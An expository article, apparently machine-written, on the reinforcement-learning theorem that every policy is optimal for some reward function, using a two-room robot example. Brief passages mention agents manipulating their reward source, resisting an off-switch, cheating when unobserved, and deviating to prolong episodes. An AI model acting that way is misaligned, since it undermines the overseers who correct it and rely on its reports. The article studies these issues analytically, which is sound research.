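# Formal constructions showing that every policy is optimal for some reward function

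## Policies, rewards and what it means to be optimal

Every way of behaving maximises some reward function. Several short constructions prove this theorem of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents acting to collect a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. A reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy collects more reward in the long run.

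The theorem covers even policies that seem aimless. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) gives the example of a robot that constantly twitches, whatever is happening around it. Most people would hesitate to say that this robot has a goal, yet constant twitching is optimal for some reward function, just as winning at chess is.

This matters to anyone who wants to infer a trained system's goal from its behaviour, which is the purpose of inverse reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that inferring the wrong reward does limited harm if the aim is only to imitate the agent and the inferred reward helps with that. Someone who wants to know the agent's actual goal needs the right reward. If "it has a goal" means only "it maximises some reward", the theorem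 could make the phrase true of everything, including the twitching robot, which is the point Shah uses it to make.

The theorem is easy to confuse with the better-known reward hypothesis. Sutton and Barto (2018) state this hypothesis in the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, as the idea that whatever people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. The theorem differs in that it starts from behaviour, which need not have come from any goal.

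### A robot in two rooms

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts step by step in a world where the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. The word "Markov" refers to this restriction. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of their book, Sutton and Barto explain that it requires a state to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. The process is written (S, A, T, R, γ), where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, R is the reward function and γ is a discount factor.

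A small example is enough for most of what follows. A robot moves between two rooms, Left and Right, and may start in either. It has two actions, stay and switch. Stay always leaves it where it is, and switch always takes it to the other room. The discount factor is 0.9. The example doesn't specify a reward function, because the theorem holds the environment fixed and lets the reward vary.

In symbols a policy is π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. A deterministic policy puts probability 1 on a single action in each state. With two rooms and two actions there are four of these:

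- Pacer always switches.
- Sitter always stays.
- Go-Left stays in Left and switches in Right, so it ends up in Left and remains there.
- Go-Right switches in Left and stays in Right.

Pacer is the nearest thing to the twitching robot that two rooms allow.

All four policies depend only on the room the robot is in now. A policy can also depend on the history, the full sequence of observations and actions so far, h = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ), and is then written π(a | h). One example is "stay for the first three steps, then pace for ever", which is none of the four because it chooses different actions in the same room at different times. If history-dependent policies are included, even two rooms allow infinitely many deterministic policies.

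The return is the sum of the rewards over time, with later rewards shrunk by powers of the discount factor:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the second, and so on. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. At 0.9, a reward is worth 90 per cent as much if it arrives one step later, and about 35 per cent as much if it arrives ten steps later. Without discounting, a robot that received 1 at every step for ever and a robot that received 2 would both have infinite returns, so there would be no way to rank them.

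With discounting, the sum is finite. Suppose the reward is 1 at every step and γ = 0.9. Then G = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … Multiplying by 0.9 gives the same series without its first term, so 0.9G = G − 1, and G = 10. In general, a constant reward of 1 gives G = 1/(1 − γ). The first ten steps contribute about 6.5 of the 10.

The value of a policy is its expected return from a given starting state:

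V(π, s) = E[G | start in s, act by π]

The E stands for an average over whatever is left to chance. Under the four deterministic policies nothing is, so value and return coincide. Take a reward that pays 1 for every step that ends with the robot in Right, and 0 otherwise. The four policies then have these values:

| Policy | Starting in Left | Starting in Right |
|---|---|---|
| Go-Right | 10 | 10 |
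| Sitter | 0 | 10 |
| Pacer | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| Go-Left | 0 | 0 |

Starting in Left, Pacer collects rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, with a discounted sum of 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. Starting in Right, it collects the same rewards one step later, so its discounted sum is nine tenths of that.

Sutton and Barto call a policy optimal if it does at least as well as every other policy from every state. Go-Right meets this standard here. Sitter does as well as Go-Right from Right but much worse from Left, so it is not optimal. Every finite Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy and may have several.

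Reinforcement learning normally starts with the reward and looks for the policy. The theorem goes the other way, from a policy to a reward.

### Versions of the claim that are easy to confuse

The definition of "optimal" allows ties. A policy is uniquely optimal when every policy that behaves differently in some reachable situation does strictly worse, which is a much stronger condition. Someone who hears that twitching is optimal probably takes it to mean that twitching beats the alternatives, but it means only that no alternative does better.

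Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that, for any finite Markov decision process without a specified reward and any policy that depends only on the current state, there is a reward function that makes the policy optimal. If the policy is deterministic, the reward function can be chosen so that no other policy is optimal. Each of the four policies in the two rooms, including Pacer, is therefore the only optimal policy under some reward function.

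Policies that choose at random can be optimal, but not uniquely optimal. According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), no Markovian reward function makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

The words "in some reachable situation" exclude pairs of policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches. If the robot always started in Left, for example, Sitter and Go-Left would both stay there for ever, and their different instructions for Right would never be used. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of this kind, in which no reward can place one policy above the other. It would be odd to count this against the theorem, since the two policies produce the same behaviour. Letting the robot start in either room removes the problem.

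Another confusion concerns the order of "every" and "some". Compare:

- For every policy there is a reward function that makes it optimal (∀π ∃R).
- There is one reward function that makes every policy optimal (∃R ∀π).

The first statement lets the reward change with the policy, while the second requires a single reward under which every policy is optimal. Both are true, and the second implies the first, but only because all policies tie. Skalse and colleagues call a reward trivial if it gives all policies the same return. If "optimal" is replaced by "uniquely optimal", the second statement becomes impossible, since Pacer and Sitter cannot both be the only optimal policy. An argument that relies on the second statement therefore cannot use the uniqueness that comes with the first.

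Neither statement means that we can freely choose which policies are optimal together. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives the exact condition. A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some reward only if we can permit one or more actions in each state so that the set contains exactly the policies that use only permitted actions. Suppose someone wants Go-Left and Go-Right to be optimal because the robot should settle in one room and it does not matter which. Go-Left stays in Left and Go-Right switches there, so both actions must be permitted in Left, and the same goes for Right. Pacer then uses only permitted actions, so it is optimal too. Abel and colleagues found the same obstacle in another two-state example, where making two opposite policies optimal forces the other two to be optimal as well.

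A reward function can make any policy optimal, but it cannot produce every ranking of the policies. Skalse and colleagues studied a world that matches the two rooms except for a discount factor of 0.5, with a coin toss to pick the starting state. The four policies can be strictly ordered in 24 ways, but only 12 of these orders can come from a reward function. The count is the same with a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.9 and with a coin-toss start, the average return of Go-Left and Go-Right always equals 0.95 times Sitter's return plus 0.05 times Pacer's. This average lies between Sitter's return and Pacer's, so Go-Left and Go-Right can never both rank above the other two.

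The last distinction is between a policy and a run. The theorem takes the whole policy as given, and Shah's version explicitly supposes that we know what the agent would do after any possible history. An observer normally knows much less. Suppose the robot starts in Left and stays there for a thousand steps. Sitter and Go-Left would both do that, and they differ only in Right, where nobody has seen the robot. A policy that stays for a thousand steps and then begins to pace fits the record equally well. Each of these policies is optimal for some reward function, so the theorem can't be used to choose among them. Inferring a policy from a run is a separate problem, and it comes before any question about rewards.

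### What the reward may depend on

So far "reward function" has covered several different things. All of them include the reward that is 0 whatever happens, under which every policy is optimal in a tie with all the others. Whether a given policy can be uniquely optimal, or even optimal under a reward that is not trivial, depends on the domain of the reward, meaning what the reward may depend on. The main possibilities, with an example of each in the two rooms, are:

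- States, R(s): 1 for each step the robot spends in Right.
- State-action pairs, R(s, a): 1 for each switch made in Left.
- Transitions, R(s, a, s′): 1 for each switch from Left that actually lands in Right.
- Final states: 1 if the robot is in Right when the process ends after twenty steps, and nothing along the way. The rewards that Sutton and Barto call natural for chess are close to this, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw or an unfinished game.
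- Whole histories, U(h): 1 if the robot has switched exactly three times. When the number belongs to a whole history, the usual name is a utility function.

Skalse and Abate show that, in a fixed environment, averaging a reward on transitions over the possible next states gives a reward on pairs that leaves every policy's value unchanged. This equivalence breaks when the environment changes. Suppose the door starts to jam, so that half of all attempts to leave Left fail. The reward on pairs in the list still gives 1 per attempt, but the reward on transitions now gives 0.5 on average.

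In the two rooms, a reward on states has two numbers to set and a reward on pairs has four, but a utility function on twenty-step histories can have about 2.1 million, one for each history (two starting rooms, and two choices at each of twenty steps). Abel and colleagues consider only rewards on states, pairs and transitions, partly because they doubt that rewards on histories are a reasonable thing for an agent to learn, given how fast the difficulty grows with length.

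A reward function with more values to set can make more policies uniquely optimal. A reward on states can favour Right, Left or neither, but it cannot reward switching itself, so Pacer can be optimal under it only in a tie with the other three policies. A reward on state-action pairs can make Pacer the only optimal policy. It cannot do the same for "stay for the first three steps, then pace for ever", because that policy uses both actions in the same room at different times, and a reward that makes it optimal has to make both actions equally good there. A utility function on histories does not have this limit, and Shah states his version of the claim for histories of observations and actions.

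## Rewards for doing whatever the policy does

A reward on state-action pairs can make Pacer the only optimal policy because it can pay for switching itself. The same trick works for any deterministic policy: pay the agent for doing what the policy does. If π(s) is the action that the policy takes in state s, define

R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

This is called the indicator reward of π, after the indicator function in mathematics, which equals 1 where a condition holds and 0 where it fails. Pacer's indicator reward is 1 for every switch and 0 for staying.

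### The proof and what it needs

If the process never ends, no policy can have a return above 1/(1 − γ), or 10 in the two rooms, because the reward at each step is at most 1. The policy π receives a reward of 1 at every step from every starting state, so its return equals this upper bound and π is optimal.

It is also uniquely optimal. A policy that behaves differently in some reachable situation has a probability p > 0 of taking another action at some step t (counting from 0), which earns a reward of 0 instead of 1. Its expected return is therefore at least pγᵗ below the maximum, whatever it does at the other steps.

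Under Pacer's reward function, switching at every step earns 10. A robot that stays once, at the first step, and then paces forever earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it stays only at the eleventh step instead, it loses 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Staying for the first three steps and then pacing forever earns 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, and Sitter earns 0.

Pacer is the only optimal policy because any lapse, however late, lowers the return. If we instead ranked policies by their average reward per step over an infinite future, another common standard, a single lapse would not change the average. Pacer would still be optimal, but it would tie with every policy that lapses a few times and then paces forever.

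The proof does not depend on where the actions lead. If the door jams half the time, Pacer still earns 10, because the reward is for the attempt. The same indicator reward therefore makes the policy optimal in every never-ending environment with the same states and actions.

Some indicator rewards are identical to rewards that anyone would call a goal, even though indicator rewards can look contrived. Go-Right's indicator reward gives 1 for switching rooms when the robot is in Left and for staying when it is in Right. Those are exactly the moves that end in Right, so this is the same reward as "1 for every step that ends with the robot in Right".

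The two rewards have different optimal policies if someone crosses the robot's wires, so that stay moves it to the other room and switch leaves it where it is. Under the reward for ending up in Right, the best policy is now to choose stay in Left and switch in Right. Under the indicator reward, the best policy is still to choose switch in Left and stay in Right, even though the robot now ends up in Left and remains there. Changing which actions lead to an outcome changes which actions are optimal under a reward for that outcome, but not under an indicator reward.

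### Policies that depend on the history

"Stay for the first three steps, then pace for ever" needs a reward on histories. Shah's construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* replaces the state with the whole history so far:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

For this policy, U gives a reward of 1 for staying while h contains fewer than three actions, and for switching after that. The policy receives 1 at every step, and any other behaviour receives less. We can treat each history as a state of a larger process in which no state recurs, so the argument above applies unchanged.

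The same construction appears in formal dress in work by Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They drop the Markov restriction, and their utility for a history up to step t is π(aₜ | h), the probability that the policy takes the latest action after the history h before it. They consider only deterministic policies, for which this is always 1 or 0. (Policies that randomise need separate treatment.)

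Everitt and colleagues apply the result to agents that can rewrite themselves. They model self-modification as an action that replaces either the agent's future policy or its future utility function. They conclude that a change of utility function can achieve any change in future policy. An agent that changes its utility function can acquire only policies that are optimal for some utility function, but the construction shows that every ordinary policy is optimal for one.

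An older version judges the history as a whole instead of paying step by step. Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, compared several designs for extremely capable agents. He had argued that agents built to maximise a reward signal share a characteristic pattern of bad behaviour, in which they manipulate whoever or whatever supplies the signal. He would have liked a similar result for agents that maximise a utility function of their own interaction history. A short proof showed him that there could be none, because every agent can be written in that form. In the notation used here, his utility function is

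U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the policy takes at that point, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy gets 1 whatever the environment does. An agent that deviates at some point with probability p gets 1 − p on average. So the policy is uniquely optimal here too, without discounting.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, start from a set of acceptable histories instead of a single policy. They propose reward modelling, which trains a model on a user's feedback and uses its output as the reward for an agent. They hope that a good enough reward will solve several problems together, including agents that resist an off-switch, cause damage as a side effect or cheat when unobserved. To show that this hope is not absurd, they let H be the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as the user intends and avoids these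 problems. If H is not empty, they argue, there is a reward function whose optimal policies all produce histories in H with probability 1. Their example rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history is in H.

When outcomes are random, requiring only that H be non-empty is slightly too weak. Suppose the door jams half the time, the robot starts in Left, and H contains only the histories in which the robot reaches Right at the first step. No policy can guarantee a history in H, so no reward can have an optimal policy that does. There must be some policy that keeps the history in H with certainty. A history that leaves H must also never return to it, or the agent could leave between rewards and come back in time for the next one. If both conditions hold and the process never ends, the familiar proof works: staying in H earns the maximum return, and any chance of leaving it lowers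 the expected return.

If H is the set of histories that a given policy can produce, both conditions hold automatically. Random events can't take the agent out of this set, because the agent leaves it only by taking an action that the policy wouldn't.

### What happens after a deviation

While the agent follows the policy, the same action is optimal under all these versions. They differ in the reward they give once the agent has deviated from the policy. The table gives the utility of four ways of behaving when the policy is Pacer. For the version from Leike and colleagues, H is the set of Pacer's histories and the reward comes at every step.

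| Behaviour | Dewey | Leike and colleagues | Shah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always switches | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Stays at the first step, then always switches | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Stays at the fourth step only | 0 | 2.71 | 9.27 |
| Always stays | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under Dewey's utility function, a history that contains one wrong action has utility 0 whatever comes next, so all continuations are equally good after a lapse. The same is true under the version from Leike and colleagues, where the agent keeps the reward it received before the lapse (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 for the first three steps) but gets none afterwards. Under Shah's version, the agent loses one reward and can still get the others, so the best thing to do after a lapse is to return to the policy.

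This makes no difference for an agent that never accidentally deviates from its policy. For example, another policy might always switch, as Pacer does, but would stay forever if it ever found that it had stayed once. Neither policy ever stays, so they behave identically and get the same utility under Dewey's utility function.

The difference matters if a faulty motor makes the robot stay at the first step although its controller chose switch. Pacing is then the only optimal way to continue under Shah's utility function, while under Dewey's every way of continuing, including sitting, is equally good. Everitt and colleagues define an optimal policy as one that does as well as possible after every history, including histories the policy would never produce. By that standard, Pacer is the only optimal policy under Shah's construction and one of a great many under Dewey's.

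### When the agent can end the process

The construction depends on the assumption that the process never ends. Suppose the two rooms have a third action, leave, which ends the episode, with no rewards afterwards. The indicator reward for the policy "leave from Left, stay in Right" is 1 for leaving from Left or staying in Right, and 0 for everything else.

Suppose the robot starts in Left. If it complies, it earns 1 and nothing afterwards. If it switches, it earns nothing for that step but moves to Right, where it can comply forever, so switching is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The policy is therefore not optimal for its own indicator reward, and Go-Right is the unique optimal policy.

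The ceiling of 10 is still correct, but the next step of the proof fails. A policy that ends the episode stops collecting 1 per step, so it doesn't reach the ceiling. Here, deviating from the policy earns more total reward because it prolongs the episode, which leaves more steps on which to follow the policy and collect the reward.

Whether this failure can occur depends on the discount factor γ. An agent that deviates from the policy gives up a reward of 1 now and gains at most γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ) in later rewards. This maximum is less than 1 when γ is below one half, so the indicator reward then works even if episodes can end. When γ is 0.9, the gain can be as large as 9. A fixed episode length, such as twenty steps, doesn't cause the failure at any discount factor, because deviating can't lengthen the episode.

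David Krueger, a co-author of the reward-modelling paper, raised this problem in reply to Shah and suggested fixing it by giving the agent no reward at any step after a deviation. Otherwise, he pointed out, the agent might deviate from the policy to avoid a terminal state and collect more utility later. Shah accepted the point and said he had been assuming a process without terminal states, in which both versions work.

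Krueger's repair amounts to using the set H of histories that the policy can produce. At the first deviation, complying is worth at least 1 and deviating is worth exactly 0, so complying is better whether or not the episode is about to end. However, the reward must now depend on the history, not just the current state and action, because staying in Right gives a reward of 1 if the robot started there and has complied ever since, but 0 if it got there by disobeying.

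A simpler repair, which needs no memory, gives a reward of 0 for compliance and −1 for each deviation. The policy then gets the highest possible return, exactly 0, however long the episode lasts, and any policy that might deviate has a negative expected return. The table compares three things the robot can do from Left.

| Behaviour from Left | Indicator reward | Nothing after a deviation | Penalty of 1 per deviation |
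|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Switch, then stay in Right for ever | 9 | 0 | −1 |
| Stay once, then leave | 0.9 | 0 | −1 |

The penalty is the indicator reward minus 1 at every step. In a process that never ends, this subtracts 10 from the return of every policy and doesn't change their ranking. Pacer's 10 becomes 0, and the 9 for a single lapse at the first step becomes −1. When episodes can end, subtracting 1 per step takes more away from long episodes than from short ones, which removes the advantage of staying alive. Adding a constant to a reward is harmless only if the agent can't affect the number of steps.

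Dewey's utility function creates no incentive to prolong the episode, because a history of one correct action has the same utility, 1, as a history of a million correct actions.

Krueger's repair is not enough when the set H is wider than one policy's histories. Suppose again that the door jams half the time, and let H contain every history without a failed attempt to go through the door from Left. From Left, the action *leave* is certain to keep the history in H and earns 1. Switching takes the history out of H half the time, but otherwise the robot reaches Right and can earn 10 in all, so switching is worth 5 on average. The optimal policy therefore switches, even though another policy is certain to stay in H. A one-time reward of −1 for leaving H, with 0 otherwise, repairs this case too. The policy that stays in H then gets 0, while switching gets −0.5 on average.

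### The policy inside the reward

A program can compute the indicator reward U(h, a) by working out what the policy does after h and returning 1 if that action is a and 0 otherwise. So the shortest program for the reward is at most a few lines longer than the shortest program for the policy. Conversely, a program can recover the policy from the reward by trying each action and choosing the one with reward 1. The two shortest programs therefore differ in length by at most a small fixed amount.

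For some policies, this kind of reward is short to describe. Pacer's reward is "1 for each switch". One of Shah's examples is an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A, and its reward can also be described in one sentence.

Another of his examples is an agent that follows a fixed table of randomly chosen actions, one for every possible history. In the two rooms with stay and switch and a limit of twenty steps, such a table has 2,097,150 entries, one for each history after which the robot has to choose an action. A coin toss determines which of the two actions goes in each entry. Counting the shorter descriptions shows that fewer than one in a thousand of these tables can be compressed by more than ten bits. The indicator reward for nearly all of them therefore also takes about two million bits to write down.

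In chess, the usual reward for the result of a game fits on one line, and someone who also knows the rules could in principle compute perfect play from it. An indicator reward for perfect play would also make perfect play optimal, but to write it down, one would already need a way to find the perfect move in every position.

After showing that a suitable reward exists, Leike and colleagues list what could still go wrong in practice. The reward model may lack the capacity to represent the reward, need an unreasonable amount of data to learn it, or generalise badly to new situations. The trained agent may also not come close enough to optimal behaviour. They note that a lookup table would be enough given unlimited data from the right distribution. Their proof shows that requiring the user to express a task as a reward does not by itself rule out any acceptable behaviour, but it gives no reason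 to think that a learnable reward will produce that behaviour.

### The dispute over Dewey's proof

Dewey's proof appeared in a draft of the paper, and early readers argued on an online forum about whether it proved anything. A later version apparently left the proof out.

The critic objected that Dewey's maximiser does not maximise anything. It simulates the original agent to find its action, labels that action "utility 1", and performs it. Deleting the label would not change what the machine does. The critic named the construction after the Texas sharpshooter, who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole.

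The defender replied that a utility maximiser is a system that assigns utilities to its possible actions and takes the action with the highest utility, and that Dewey's construction fits this description. The defender saw no problem with the construction containing a copy of the original agent, since it behaves as the agent would in the same environment. The defender added that the labelling steps are also needed, because without them the construction would not be a utility maximiser and the proof would fail.

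In a related Usenet thread, which Tyler (2011) opened in April of that year under the title *Learning What to Value*, Curt Welch argued that any physical version of such an agent consists of two machines, one that calculates expected value and another that picks the action with the highest result. He was concerned with whether an intelligent agent would tamper with the first machine, but his division also helps to locate the disagreement about the proof. For a chess program, the first machine would contain the rules and the score for a win. For Dewey's construction, it would contain the entire original agent, and the second machine would only have to find the action with a value of 1.

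The defender is right about the definition. We can write a program that computes a utility for each available action, by running the original policy and checking whether it picks that action, and then takes the action with the highest utility. This program does compare its options. But the critic is right that it explains nothing, because replacing the loop with a direct call to the original policy would leave the behaviour identical in every environment and after every history.

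These positions are compatible, because the theorem only establishes that a suitable utility function exists, not that the agent computes this function or acts because of it. The proof shows that an agent can be modelled as a utility maximiser, but it does not show that the agent works by weighing utilities.

Another participant tried a counterexample: a chooser that takes A when offered A or B, B when offered B or C, and C when offered C or A. No utilities assigned to A, B and C alone fit this pattern. Utilities assigned to each combination of offer and choice do fit it, but the participant also observed that this writes the chooser's rule into the utility function.

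An observer who knows the policy can calculate U(h, a) in advance for every history and action, and can predict exactly as much from it as from the policy itself. The critic also objected that such a utility function can only be calculated in hindsight, so no observer could use it to predict anything. That objection is too strong when the policy is known, but it is fair when the observer has only a record of what the agent has already done.

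### Explaining one run and explaining a policy

The construction is even easier when we only have to explain a record of past behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any observed history of behaviour is consistent with a utility function that rates this history above every other. Shah gives the same construction for a deterministic world, where we saw the agent choose one history over the others and so put that history at the top of its preference ordering.

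Suppose the robot starts in Left and stays there for twenty steps. If this exact history has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0, the robot has behaved optimally. A utility function built the same way from any other robot's history would make that robot's behavior optimal too, even if it chose its moves by flipping a coin.

The recipe also works when outcomes depend on chance. If the door can jam, there may be no policy that guarantees the observed history. But at each step, the observed action keeps that history possible, while any other action reduces its probability to zero. Taking the observed actions is therefore still optimal under this utility function, as long as the observed history could happen.

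The recipe leaves nearly all of a policy's choices open. In the two-room example with the actions stay and switch, a policy for twenty steps specifies 2,097,150 choices. The utility function built from the record determines only the twenty that the robot actually faced. If the robot had started in Right, the observed history would have been impossible, every remaining history would have had a utility of 0, and all policies would have tied.

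Dewey's and Shah's constructions start from more information and determine more of the policy's choices. If the policy is Sitter, Dewey's utility function determines forty choices, twenty for a start in Left and twenty for a start in Right, but none after a deviation. Shah's determines all 2,097,150, including those Sitter would make after switching by mistake.

An observer who has seen only the run from Left has to guess the policy before using Shah's construction, because Sitter and Go-Left both fit that run.

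A second run, with the robot starting in Right, could distinguish Sitter from Go-Left. Staying is the only optimal action there under Sitter's indicator reward, and switching is the only optimal action under Go-Left's. If the robot switches once and then stays in Left, it is not maximising Sitter's reward. The utility function built from the first run alone would have been consistent with any result of the second.

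## Constant rewards, under which every policy is optimal

Each construction so far starts from a policy, or from a record of behaviour, and builds a reward to fit it. A constant reward fits every policy without any information about it. Suppose the process never ends and every step pays the same number c, whatever the robot does. Every policy then has the same return from every starting state:

G = c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

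Since no policy does better than any other, all of them are optimal.

In the two rooms, a reward of 1 at every step gives Pacer, Sitter, Go-Left and Go-Right a return of 10 each. The return is also 10 for "stay for the first three steps, then pace for ever" and for a robot that tosses a coin before every move. The proof doesn't use the states or actions, so it would still hold if a door jammed or wires were crossed.

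One constant reward therefore makes every policy optimal (∃R ∀π), but the optimal policy is no longer unique, because a constant reward, unlike an indicator reward, cannot distinguish between any two policies. It also contains far less information. The indicator reward for a random table of actions is about as long as the table, but the constant reward takes only a few characters, and nobody could recover the table from it.

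### How endings break the tie

The proof requires every policy to collect the reward for the same length of time. Suppose the robot can again end the episode by choosing *leave*. A robot that leaves at its nth step has a return of c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which depends on n unless c is 0.

| Behaviour | Reward of 1 per step | Reward of −1 per step | Reward of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 1 | −1 | 0 |
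| Leave at the second step | 1.9 | −1.9 | 0 |
| Leave at the tenth step | 6.5 | −6.5 | 0 |
| Never leave | 10 | −10 | 0 |

When the robot can leave, the only constant reward that makes every policy optimal is zero. With a constant reward of 1, the optimal policies are exactly those that never leave, while with a constant reward of −1 the robot should leave immediately.

A low discount factor doesn't help here, although it did for the indicator reward, because one more step always adds γⁿc to the return, and this is never 0 if c and γ aren't. A constant reward does make every policy optimal if the agent can't affect the length of the episode. If every episode lasts twenty steps, a reward of 1 gives every policy a return of 8.78. The length can also be random. If the power fails with probability 0.1 after each step, whatever the robot does, every policy has an expected return of 1/(1 − 0.81),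 or about 5.26.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a more general version of this result for an idealised agent that knows its environment and maximises expected return. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it at once, provided some other action has a value above 0. If rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the range of rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore turns an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it.

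The same problem appeared in practice in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert. Some methods train a network called the discriminator to tell the expert's moves from the agent's, and give the agent a higher reward when its moves look like the expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) noted in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that one common formula for this reward is never negative, so it acts partly as a bonus for staying alive, while another is never positive and acts partly as a penalty for staying alive.

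Their example has two ordinary states and a goal that ends the episode. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, they calculate rewards of about 0.3 for the first move, 0.477 for the last, and close to 0 for going back. The expert's route has a discounted return of about 0.77. Going back once and repeating the first move before finishing raises the return to about 1.06, so the agent is rewarded more for this detour than for copying the expert.

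*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turns the problem into a test almost identical to the two rooms with *leave*. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or end the episode early. Every step gives a reward of 1 in one version and −1 in the other. The paper tests three implementations of the same imitation algorithm. Two matched the expert when the reward was 1, but did worse than random behaviour when it was −1. The third succeeded at −1 and failed at 1. A good score on just one version could therefore reflect a bias towards long or short episodes instead of successful imitation.

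The bias also appears in less artificial tasks. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents with only positive rewards ran to the time limit in every environment and failed to learn the task. Negative rewards worked well when finishing the task was the only way to end an episode. When episodes could end in other ways, negative rewards produced shorter episodes but fewer successes than the paper's proposed neutral rewards.

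Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by letting the algorithm learn a reward for the state after the episode ends. In the two-room example, we can treat leaving as a move to a third room with no exit, where the reward is by convention 0 forever. If the third room also gives a reward of 1 per step, leaving at once is worth 1 + 9 = 10, the same as never leaving, and the tie returns. So a reward of "1 per step until the end" isn't really constant, because it changes to 0 when the robot leaves.

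### A trivial reward that looks like a goal

A reward can vary from step to step and still give all policies the same return. The standard way to build one is potential shaping, which Skalse and Abate trace to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). We assign a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and pay the agent

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. Designers usually add these payments to an existing reward to speed up learning, and Ng, Harada and Russell proved that the addition leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Here the payments are the whole reward.

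Give Left a potential of 1 and Right a potential of 0. Each move then pays 0.9 times the potential of the next room minus the potential of the present one:

| Move | Payment |
|---|---|
| Stay in Left | 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 |
| Switch from Left to Right | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Switch from Right to Left | 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 |
| Stay in Right | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Someone who saw this list might think that the designer wanted the robot in Left, since entering Left earns 0.9 and leaving it costs 1. But the returns show no such preference:

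| Policy | Starting in Left | Starting in Right |
|---|---|---|
| Sitter | −0.1 × 10 = −1 | 0 |
| Go-Left | −0.1 × 10 = −1 | 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 |
| Go-Right | −1 + 0 = −1 | 0 |
| Pacer | (−1 + 0.81)/(1 − 0.81) = −1 | (0.9 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.81) = 0 |

The return depends on the starting room, which the robot doesn't choose, but not on anything it does afterwards. This holds for every policy, because the payments cancel in sequence. Over two steps they add up to

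(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

After n steps the sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The first term goes to 0 as n grows, so the sum approaches −Φ(s₀), which is −1 from Left and 0 from Right.

The robot receives a reward of 0.9 when it enters Left, −0.1 for each step it stays there, and −1 when it leaves. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later penalties exactly cancel the reward for entering, so entering Left adds nothing to the robot's total discounted reward, however long it stays.

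The four rewards make every policy optimal at only one discount factor. Lowering it to 0.5 gives later rewards less weight, so Go-Left becomes uniquely optimal, with a return of 0.8 from Right, where Sitter gets 0. Raising it to 0.99 gives later rewards more weight, and Go-Right becomes uniquely optimal. A constant reward makes every policy optimal at every discount factor.

An episode may also end before the reward the robot gained from shaping is cancelled. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that, in a finite episode, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) depends on the final state and can change which policy is optimal. In an episode of twenty steps, finishing in Left rather than Right adds 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, to the robot's return. A constant reward would still make every policy optimal here, since every episode has the same length.

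In a process that never ends, constant rewards are a case of potential shaping. If both rooms have a potential of −10, every move earns a reward of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. When the robot can leave, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, require the state that ends the process to have a potential of 0. The reward for leaving must then be 0.9 × 0 + 10 = 10. A reward of 1 for every ordinary step and 10 for leaving is trivial, because the robot's discounted total is 10 whether it leaves at once, later or never. The plain constant reward gives only 1 for leaving, so it favours staying.

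### Which rewards are trivial

Skalse and Abate prove a theorem that identifies all the trivial rewards, with returns averaged over the possible starting states. Two rewards rank all policies in the same way exactly when we can turn one into the other by three kinds of change:

- adding potential shaping,
- multiplying by a positive constant,
- changing the payments for different outcomes of the same action without changing their average.

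All policies are equally good under the zero reward, so the trivial rewards are the ones we can get from it using the three changes. Multiplying zero by a constant gives zero again, so only the other two changes can produce other trivial rewards.

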